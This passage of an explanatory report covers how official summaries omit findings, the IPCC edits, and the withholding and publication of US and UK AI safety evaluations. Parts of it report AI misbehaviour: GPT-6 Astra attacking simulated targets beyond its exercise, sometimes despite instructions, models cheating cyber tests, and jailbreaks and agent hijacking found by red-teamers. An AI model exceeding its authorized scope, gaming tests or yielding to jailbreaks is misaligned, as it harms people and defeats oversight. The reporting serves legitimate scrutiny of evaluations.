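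Disputed passages sometimes grew longer. The 2013 findings on observed warming grew from 132 words to 217, and those on the apparent slowdown in warming from 54 to 128. A box on Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which sets out the convention's objective, disappeared from the 2014 synthesis, but a box on the same article in the impacts summary grew from 445 words to 593. Mach and colleagues suggest that large cuts happened when governments failed to reach consensus, and that how the chairs ran a session also mattered.

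The two summaries with the highest values of F came from especially tense sessions. Delegates may have deleted more because they were at odds. But the authors may also have rewritten much of the draft before the session, and the unfamiliar text may have put delegates in a worse mood. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, or whether both were.

A more detailed study of the 2014 impacts summary found 886 revisions. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the plenary session, and 288 were made during it. The plenary revisions were about a third of the total but accounted for 46% of the added length.

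Each revision received up to two of 11 codes for its purpose. The table shows the main codes as shares of all the codes for each stage.

| Purpose | Before the session | During the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

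Most of these edits look useful, and they suggest that governments often used the session to ask for more examples and more policy-relevant material. However, the codes describe the purpose of each edit, not whether a finding survived, and an edit for clarity can still soften a finding. The totals also can't be used to calculate the share of findings retained, because a corrected word and a deleted result might each count as one revision.

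The coders weren't independent either. Three of the four researchers had edited the report whose summary they coded, and they relied on their own knowledge of why the text had changed. This gave them information no outsider could have had, but they also had a reason to see the process favorably. Mach did the coding and checked it in a second pass. Freeman, the only one of the four who had not edited the report, then served as second coder, and they discussed each disagreement until they resolved it. They don't report how often they disagreed.

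The division between the two stages also needs care, because the authors made their 598 revisions after reading governments' written comments, which may have prompted some of the changes.

### How well language models detect missing text

Language models are surprisingly bad at identifying what was cut from a text, even when they are given both versions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. They then gave 14 models the original and shortened versions and asked for the missing lines.

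The score was F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. On the code, no model scored above 40%. An ordinary comparison program would find almost every missing line in a fraction of a second, because the remaining lines were unchanged.

When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested did far better, scoring about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. They suspect that models miss deletions because the attention mechanism works by relating the words in a text to one another, and a gap contains no words. Scores rose by 36% on average when the researchers put a marker in place of each missing line, which supports this explanation.

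Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for anyone checking a government report, because an editor may have removed only one or two sentences.

These models are old, but studies from 2026 have found the same imbalance. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) planted errors in answer keys and asked three open models to correct them. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong additions, but the two smaller ones recovered 10% and 15% of the deleted answers. The largest recovered 38%, but it also proposed more than five false additions for every error-free key. A stronger reviewer narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

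*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions, and model judges still passed them 78% to 99% of the time. Larger judges did no better. But the judges were asked whether the answer followed, and they could reasonably pass a solution whose missing step was easy to infer.

The most detailed evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, who studied medical notes. Like public summaries, these are short accounts of a longer source. The researchers made 500 flawed notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered, and paired each with a sound version. They then asked a model to judge the notes against transcripts, using eight methods. The model gave the flawed note the worse score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been removed (50% is chance).

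Better wording and repeated questioning made little difference. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. The question "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" gives the model something more definite to look for than "Is anything missing?"

The best version of this approach caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of sound ones. The catch rate was 59% for omissions that the researchers graded as critical, according to the companion study *One note in three* (2026).

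If 25 of 100 summaries had an omission, a checker that caught 37% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones would flag about 14. It would be right about nine of those and miss 16 faulty summaries. These figures may be optimistic, because the companion study found that the cut-off scores from the test did not carry over to notes from commercial products. Wastl and colleagues also found that software did much worse on real Swiss government pages than on artificial test material.

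Both methods that list facts first also failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A government summary could pass such a check if an editor deleted the 40% from the key findings but left it in a footnote.

Stronger models may do better, particularly if they can reason before answering. In most of the tests by Fox and colleagues, the model had to answer without reasoning, and one of their instructions worked much better when the model was allowed to reason. People aren't especially good at this task either. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, but they missed omissions about as often as other errors.

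Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) propose a different test in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. In the filter example, this would mean replacing "40%" in the report with other figures, leaving the summary unchanged, and measuring the probability a language model assigns to the summary each time. That probability should drop if the summary mentions the 40% and barely change if it omits the figure. So far they have tried this on only 80 matched pairs of summaries, using four open models.

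For now, a comparison program is the best tool for two versions of the same text. A language model is more useful for comparing a summary with a long report, if it gets the list of findings and has to quote the passage that contains each one. Even then, it shouldn't be the only check.

### From a change to its cause

Hermansson and Cross note that the drafting of a political text can reflect power struggles, quality control, censorship and routine work at the same time. Researchers' categories for edits don't help much in telling these apart. Lan and colleagues describe a simple scheme that classes a change of meaning as an elaboration, a verification or a simplification. Under that scheme, an official who deleted an embarrassing result would probably appear to have simplified the text.

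Five kinds of evidence can help distinguish the main explanations.

| Evidence | Correction | Shortening | Protection of secrets | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a reviewer's comment or a new analysis | When the text exceeds a length limit | During security or legal review | After contact with a political office |
| Editor | A scientist or technical reviewer | A writer or press officer | A security officer or lawyer | An official with no part in the research |
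| Stated reason | A specific error | A specific limit | A specific kind of secret | None, or one that doesn't fit the change |
| The scientists | Agree that there was an error | Accept the cut, perhaps with regret | Agree that the detail is sensitive | Object, or learn of the change afterwards |
| Underlying report | Contains the same correction | Still contains the finding | Lacks the same detail in its public version | Still contains the finding, or changes without new evidence |

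A correction is the easiest of these to verify. If officials removed the 40% because of a faulty thermometer, they should have corrected the full report too. If the full report still contains the figure, either they forgot to update it or the thermometer wasn't the real reason. A matching change in the full report is weaker evidence if it was made after the change to the summary, because someone may have altered the report to fit.

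A reader can test the claim that editors cut material for lack of space by comparing the lengths of the two texts and checking what the editors added. If a press release drops the hot-water result and adds a quotation from the minister, there was no shortage of space. The 2014 mitigation summary grew by more than a quarter, so lack of space can't easily explain why its section on international cooperation lost two thirds of its words. If the drafters ranked the findings in advance, a reader can also check whether the editors cut the lowest-ranked ones first.

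Secrecy should usually affect details more than results. A trade secret in the filter's resin is a reason to remove the formula, but not the 40% figure. Sometimes the result is sensitive too, for example if an attacker could use it to choose which system to target. Officials could then often publish a less specific version or at least disclose the redaction. If they did neither, they should be able to say why.

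Pressure is the hardest explanation to establish, because it changes a text in much the same ways as shortening does. A late change is weak evidence of pressure on its own, because many proper edits happen late. The editor's job title is not decisive either, since a political appointee can spot a real mistake.

The value of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a cut was made under pressure. If 80% of cuts made under pressure come late and 60% of other cuts do too, learning that this cut came late raises the probability only to 25%. If scientists object in writing to 60% of cuts made under pressure but to only 5% of other cuts, finding such an objection would raise the probability from 20% to 75%.

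Nobody knows the real percentages, but the example shows why one memorandum from the time, such as Mahoney's on the White House's climate edits, can be worth more than a detailed timeline.

An edit can have more than one cause. Mach and colleagues assigned two purposes to most revisions. An official may have a good reason to shorten a paragraph but a bad reason for choosing which sentence to cut. The honest approach then is to report both explanations and the evidence for each.

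Before publishing a comparison, an investigator should send the agency a list of the omitted and softened findings and ask for the reason for each change. Others can check a specific answer, such as the name of the faulty instrument. If the agency declines to answer, the investigator can still report that five of eight adverse findings are missing from the released text and that no document explains why.

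## What governments have published and withheld about AI safety tests

For US government tests of AI models, the public often has neither a draft nor a released text to compare. As far as outsiders can tell, officials have mostly withheld results rather than edited them. The table lists the main items in order.

| Date | Item | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | NIST exercise in attacking AI systems | Results | NIST never published the report |
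| November 2024 | US–UK evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Results | The two institutes published it |
| September 2025 | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek | Results | NIST published the report and a press release |
| May 2026 | Agreements to test three companies' models | Agreements | The Commerce Department announced them, then removed the page |
| June 2026 | CAISI's model assessments | Results | White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing |
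| July 2026 | US–UK evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model | Results | Some results came out despite the halt |
| July 2026 | White House framework for testing new models | Rules | The government has withheld all of it |
| October 2026 | Scores on the DualChem chemistry questions | Results | Scale AI, not the government, published them |
| November 2026 | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Methods | NIST published it for comment |

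### The joint reports of 2024

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models. NIST announced that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. A timeline by the EA Crux Project, an online reference site, dates the first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to November 2024. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

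The results of tests under these agreements went to both the developer and the public. This arrangement makes sense for security, because the company can fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But it also lets a government stop informing the public while continuing the testing and private feedback as before, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

### The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

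Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days red-teaming at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises a WIRED investigation, published in August 2025, into what happened to the results.

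The targets included a tool for making video avatars, a security product and Meta's language model Llama. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama would explain how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The number 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the researchers made or how serious each weakness was, which a published report would normally include.

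The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on the risks of generative AI, and participants reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. The unpublished report was therefore awkward for NIST as well as for the companies.

Several people told WIRED that the finished report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, officials appointed under President Biden presumably first decided to withhold it, because they expected objections that nobody had yet raised. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco.

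One participant suspected a different motive, political resistance to work on diversity. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the new administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its framework, which is consistent with that suspicion. But the plan also called for the kind of red-teaming that participants had done in the exercise. The Department of Commerce and NIST declined to comment.

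The evidence that NIST withheld a finished report is fairly good, since several people described it. The evidence about the reason is weaker, because it consists of inconsistent anonymous recollections, and no memo or email supporting any of them has become public.

### Publishing on Chinese models

The Action Plan also directed CAISI to research and publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. The first major result was the DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025. Its press release opened with a claim about American superiority and left out the analysts' caveats.

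In its release, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

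The first of these findings is much more useful than the other two because it includes both rates. "12 times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, and the difference would matter to a developer choosing a model. The release did at least state that the hijacked agents did their damage in a simulation.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the release that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The benchmarks alone don't establish that policy conclusion. The evaluation covered seven models and only one Chinese developer, and it doesn't show how a model would behave after a company had added its own safeguards. However, NIST published the full report at the same time, so readers could look up the methods and limitations.

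Selective publication is a bigger problem than wording. In its account of the Action Plan, NIST mentioned publication only for evaluations of Chinese models, although it also gave CAISI the task of assessing American ones. A government can mislead readers without altering any report if it publishes only the tests that its rivals fail.

### The halt of June 2026

On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would hand over new models for security testing before releasing them. Six days later, the announcement's web page showed only an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later redirected to the website of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the change.

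People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal, in a story that Hindustan Times carried, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. An administration might reasonably not want to advertise agreements that a forthcoming order could change. But a note on the page explaining this would have avoided much of the suspicion, and the removal couldn't make the agreements secret after the press had covered them.

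In the order he signed on 2 June, President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (NPR, 2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the testing section authorises mandatory licensing. The order also called for a classified process to measure what models can do. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop this process in consultation with the White House and other agencies.

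CAISI already tested models for such risks, and some officials thought the order gave its work to a new group. In the following week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results within the government.

The only evidence for the instruction comes from anonymous sources, but CAISI's later silence is consistent with it. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny the halt when asked about it. She said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

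The reason officials gave implied that the pause would be temporary. However, the White House finished the testing framework that the order required by the start of August, and the centre had still not resumed regular publication in November. Either officials think the order has not been fully carried out, or they have found another reason to continue the pause.

### An incomplete exception

The halt was partial. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter, he cites a July evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI (Khanna, 2026).

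Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) cites reporting that the centre's latest work omitted information on content manipulation. The DeepSeek report had included such results, so readers who compared the two publications could notice the gap, just as readers could have noticed when the EPA dropped climate change from its annual air quality report.

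The absence of censorship results is the closest thing to a cut finding in the US record on AI, but it is far from proof that one was cut. CAISI may have tested for censorship and left the results out, or it may not have run the test. A joint evaluation may also have a narrower scope because both partners have to agree on it. A list of the tests CAISI planned and ran would settle the question, and Khanna could ask for it without requesting sensitive results.

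### The confidential framework and the lawsuit

The framework sets out how the government will review new models. The administration finished it by the order's deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, several technology companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) called the current draft. She reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

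The companies whose models the government would review had therefore read rules that the public had not seen. On 10 September the framework was still secret, and CBS News (2026) reported that the government did not have to release the results of its reviews or name the companies taking part.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Allen, who works for Protect Democracy, argued that the government was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

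The first response came quickly, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that its 132 pages were almost entirely blacked out. He did learn from them that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

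The government also had to list what it was withholding and why. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 60 pages.

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal or privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Internal or privileged advice |
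| 28 e-mails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

An outsider can learn more from the list than from the 132 blacked-out pages. For instance, the e-mails began more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were already clearing customers for early access before the rules were finished. No record's description matches the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The list makes a complete refusal more like a disclosed redaction, because readers know which documents exist and what to argue about.

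Some of the government's grounds for withholding the framework are stronger than others. The exemption for internal advice usually protects texts that officials wrote before they reached a decision, so it may not cover this framework, which the White House had described as complete. But that exemption also covers presidential communications, which courts may protect even after a decision. If the framework is properly classified, the national security exemption is enough on its own to withhold it.

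It is less certain whether all seven pages needed to be classified. A White House spokesperson had earlier defended the secrecy by saying the administration would not broadcast material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The remark, reported in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, suggests at least some of the material was unclassified at the time. In October, the government said it could not separate out a single releasable passage. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

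Even if Protect Democracy won completely, no test results would become public, because its request covers only the rules of the process. To get an evaluation, someone would have to file a separate request, and the government would probably cite the same exemptions.

### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties have asked about the secrecy. The first was apparently Ted Budd, a Republican senator, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He defended publication on grounds of competitiveness, which the administration also says it cares about, arguing that the research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks.

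Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its limits on access to advanced models. They warned that customers who fear sudden restrictions under a "black-box" process may switch to Chinese models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. An evaluation could follow the same format.

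Such letters have little force when the writers are in the minority, because a department can easily ignore questions that nobody can force it to answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) gives the department until 6 November to respond. Her complaint was about oversight in general, not AI tests specifically.

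That may change in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that incoming committee leaders have promised investigations and subpoenas on AI. The best evidence on the climate edits and the CDC's weekly reports also came from committees whose majority opposed the president. A committee could demand CAISSI's drafts, which a FOIA request would probably not obtain, but it might have to read some of them in a secure room and publish very little.

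The House science committee has also advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect publication only if the law also required the centre to publish.

### Reporting to a White House office

On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and did not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new "Super Intelligence Force" and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

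The centre was in a weak position to resist. It had lost one director within days of his appointment in April and his successor a few months later, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director. Critics told AP that the White House might politicise the centre's work and that its findings could be "altered or muted" to suit the technology industry.

One risk of an informal arrangement is that it may leave few records. NIST's ordinary review system logs who handled a text, but a request from a White House office might come by telephone. The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy, which lost its ban on political interference in August, applies to the department's own people and might not restrain a White House adviser. FOIA doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, so it matters which office the staff report to.

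Others told AP that the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument is serious because the centre's independence had not brought it much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, describes how the administration blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the centre's evaluations had little apparent effect on the decision.

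But the centre could advise the White House without letting it control publication. Central banks regularly brief ministers and still publish their own forecasts. If closeness to the White House is meant to give the centre's findings more weight, the administration could show this by letting the centre publish again.

### The security case

Governments have sound reasons to keep parts of an AI evaluation, such as test questions and details that would help an attacker, secret. Before the halt, Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software weaknesses, which made the risk of helping attackers more pressing. Companies also give the government confidential material, including the customer lists from which it picks trusted partners, and might stop cooperating if that material leaked.

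These arguments support withholding transcripts, exploits, customer names and test questions. They give much less support to withholding success rates, test conditions or the definition of a "covered model". Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article, accepts that some details should stay classified but argues for restricting only those. It also points out that secrecy invites suspicion that approval depends on political favour, and that this suspicion can hurt a company whose model passed on its merits.

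A defender of the halt could reply that a series of results can be harmful even if each one is harmless. If a government publishes every model's score on every kind of attack, a foreign intelligence service learns which model to steal and roughly how good the government's tests are. A bare success rate on a classified benchmark could also reveal what the agencies are worried about. This is the best argument for restricting results as well as details. But it applies mainly to new American models, not to Chinese models like DeepSeek's that anyone can download and test.

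### What Britain publishes

UK AISI publishes test results despite facing the same dangers. Its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview gave success rates on simulated attacks, the computing limits, and how the tests were easier than a real attack. In September it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The developers of both models considered them dangerous enough to restrict. The reports are good evidence that a government can release useful findings about such models, though they don't prove that every unpublished American result would be equally safe to release.

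The British reports have gaps too. The April report covered only the model's cyber capabilities and gave no results for biology or chemistry. The institute also hasn't said in its published reports how many tests it has run without publishing the results. Without that number, readers can't calculate what share of its evaluations it publishes or check whether the unpublished ones have anything in common.

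Some British findings become public only through the companies. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, the American centre. CAISI may have found nothing or reported its findings privately, or the companies may have left them out. The companies write these documents, so they decide whether to mention a weakness and how to describe it.

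It is less clear how much say a developer has over the wording of the institute's own reports. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it depends largely on developers' goodwill for early access to models. A developer that disliked a draft could hint at withdrawing that access without making a written request for changes. Developers also have legitimate reasons to see drafts, such as correcting errors or fixing a vulnerability before publication. If each report stated whether the developer had seen a draft and what changes it had requested, readers could judge the developer's influence for themselves.

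The most likely explanation for the difference in openness between the British and American institutes since June is that officials in Washington told the American institute to stop publishing. Distance from politicians does not explain the British institute's openness. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former official of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director, as Transformer reported. Its larger budget doesn't explain much, because a web post costs very little compared with the tests behind it.

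### Methods still come out

AP described CAISSI as having stopped publishing its research. This is largely right about results for particular models but too broad as a description of everything the centre does. On 24 November NIST released a draft guide to evaluating uplift, or how much a model helps a novice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.)

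A guide of this kind can help outside researchers design better tests and criticise the government's own. But in the water filter example, it would be like the instructions for measuring lead. A family could not learn from those instructions that their tap filter removes only 40% of the lead from hot water.

Results from the centre's work can also reach the public through a partner. The government chose chemistry as the subject of the DualChem questions, and a researcher at Scale AI worked on them with CAISSI. Scale then tested models on the questions and released the scores in October. FedScoop reported that the models generally answered about half the questions correctly. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found that they did not.

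These findings are useful, but Scale, which sells testing services to governments and businesses, chose which ones to announce. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He may well be right, but if the government's analysis stays private, the public will see only the company's summary of the tests.

### Have officials altered an AI evaluation's findings?

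The press coverage, congressional letters and court papers from this period contain no documented case of officials altering an AI evaluation's findings between a draft and the public summary. But there is good evidence that officials withheld results and removed an announcement. The critics in AP's story were describing what could happen under the new reporting arrangement, not something they had seen.

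The DeepSeek release left out caveats and added the Secretary's conclusions, but it is not a case of officials altering or suppressing analysts' findings, because the full report came out alongside it and no earlier draft has surfaced that shows an official changing them. The missing censorship results that Khanna asked about might be such a case if someone establishes that CAISI had the results and intended to publish them.

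The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no alteration has occurred. Investigators exposed the edits to the fracking study and the climate reports after obtaining drafts, and no draft of a CAISI evaluation appears to have become public. The halt has also left fewer summaries to check, and an official who dislikes a result has little reason to rewrite it if the government won't publish the evaluation.

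## Checking a government summary of an AI evaluation

Without a draft, a reader of a government AI evaluation must rely on what was released. They can check whether the summary includes enough detail to be judged and compare it with the developer's own account of the same test. Both checks are harder for AI models than for water or vaccines.

A government summary of an AI evaluation can be hard to check, partly because some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. Anyone can recompute the CDC vaccine study's raw estimate from the patient counts, and nobody can misuse those counts. The evidence from an AI evaluation may include the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards.

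The developer also owns the model, and American and British government testing depends on voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. The EPA had a similar problem when it couldn't reach an agreement with any company to test water near new wells, but it could still study water that belonged to other people.

Models also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, GPT-6.2 Astra went on general release in mid-November, about 11 weeks later. If clearance takes two months, a summary may describe a model that its developer is about to replace.

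Outsiders often can't repeat the test. UK AISI tests some models before release and with their cyber classifiers (filters that block help with hacking) switched off. If a member of the public tried the same task and the model refused, that would not show that UK AISI was wrong.

### What a summary has to state

Six items make a result much easier to judge. The table applies them to UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The details come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

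| Item | What goes wrong without it | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Readers apply the result to a different model | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Readers can't tell what an ordinary user could do | Off |
| Effort spent drawing out the capability | A failure may only mean that the testers stopped early | GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 |
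| Number of runs | A lucky success looks like a reliable skill | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |
| Success criterion | "Succeeded" could mean almost anything | Administrative control of the network's research section |
| Withheld material, and the reason | Readers take the summary for the whole result | Unclear |

OpenAI told reporters that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

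Summaries usually say too little about how much computing a model was allowed to use. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising this limit changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A summary that reports a model's failure should therefore state the limit.

The summary's count of runs should include the ones that the testers excluded. UK AISI disclosed that an unrelated infrastructure problem had cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure lowers the success rate from 100% to 92%, which hardly matters here, but an evaluator who dropped unfinished runs without saying so could hide real failures. The summary should also give the rule for when to stop testing. The institute has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by testing more where a result is uncertain and stopping once the estimate is precise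 or stable. But testers who decide when to stop after seeing results could also stop when the results suit them.

The success criterion should specify whether cheating counts as success. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the right answer by exploiting a flaw in the test has shown some skill, but perhaps not the skill described in the summary's headline.

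The institute disclosed weaknesses in the Zero Energy test. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. An agency that wanted to make the results sound as alarming as possible could have omitted these details.

The report is less clear about whether the institute withheld results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute's belief that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". This could mean that the models would do better with more effort, or that the institute has stronger results it didn't publish, and one more sentence would have made clear which.

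Engadget's headline also shows why the median is worth reporting. The five hours in the headline was the time of the fastest run, and the median was almost three times as long.

### GPT-6 Astra in two accounts

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported how a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated cybersecurity exercises. In some runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside the exercise without being asked to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives completed attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

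OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had described UK AISI's tests more than three weeks earlier. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Comparing the two accounts is the closest available substitute for comparing a draft with a release.

| Question | UK AISI's findings, 28 September | OpenAI's system card, 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| How often did Astra attack outside the exercise? | 29.2% of runs | 60 of 499 runs (12%) |
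| Did clearer instructions stop it? | Mostly; it still did so "occasionally" | Almost; 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| How did older models do? | 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for GPT-5.5 | No figures for this test |
| Did the model ask permission? | Often, while the older models never did | In 81% of cases |
| What is the main doubt? | Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation | The same, and the tests covered few kinds of behaviour |

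The accounts describe the same behaviour and the same main doubt about it. The card's counts also show that the news headline gives a wrong impression. The 12% comes from runs in which the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, so "despite being told not to" fits the 2 runs in 500 much better.

The difference between 12% and 29.2% is harder to explain, and chance is an unlikely reason. The 95% Wilson interval for 60 of 499 is 9.5% to 15.2%. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs behind the later percentages, but 14 and 3 out of 48 would round to them, and so would 140 and 30 out of 480. The interval for Astra would be 18% to 43% with 48 runs and 25% to 33% with 480. Neither overlaps with the earlier interval, although this assumes that the runs were independent.

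The later figure, 29.2%, is higher than the earlier 12% even though it counts only completed attacks, which should make it lower. The card says that UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments, so the institute may have changed the scenarios or tested another version of the model. Neither the card nor Help Net Security's article explains the difference, so calling the 12% a softened version of the 29.2% would be a guess.

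The card's omission of UK AISI's comparison with older models matters more. In its one-line description of its report, the institute says that Astra conducts this activity "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". The overview at the front of the card says that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at "staying within its authorized scope". It doesn't mention UK AISI's finding, which appears only in a later section and without the comparison. A separate OpenAI safety overview also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall.

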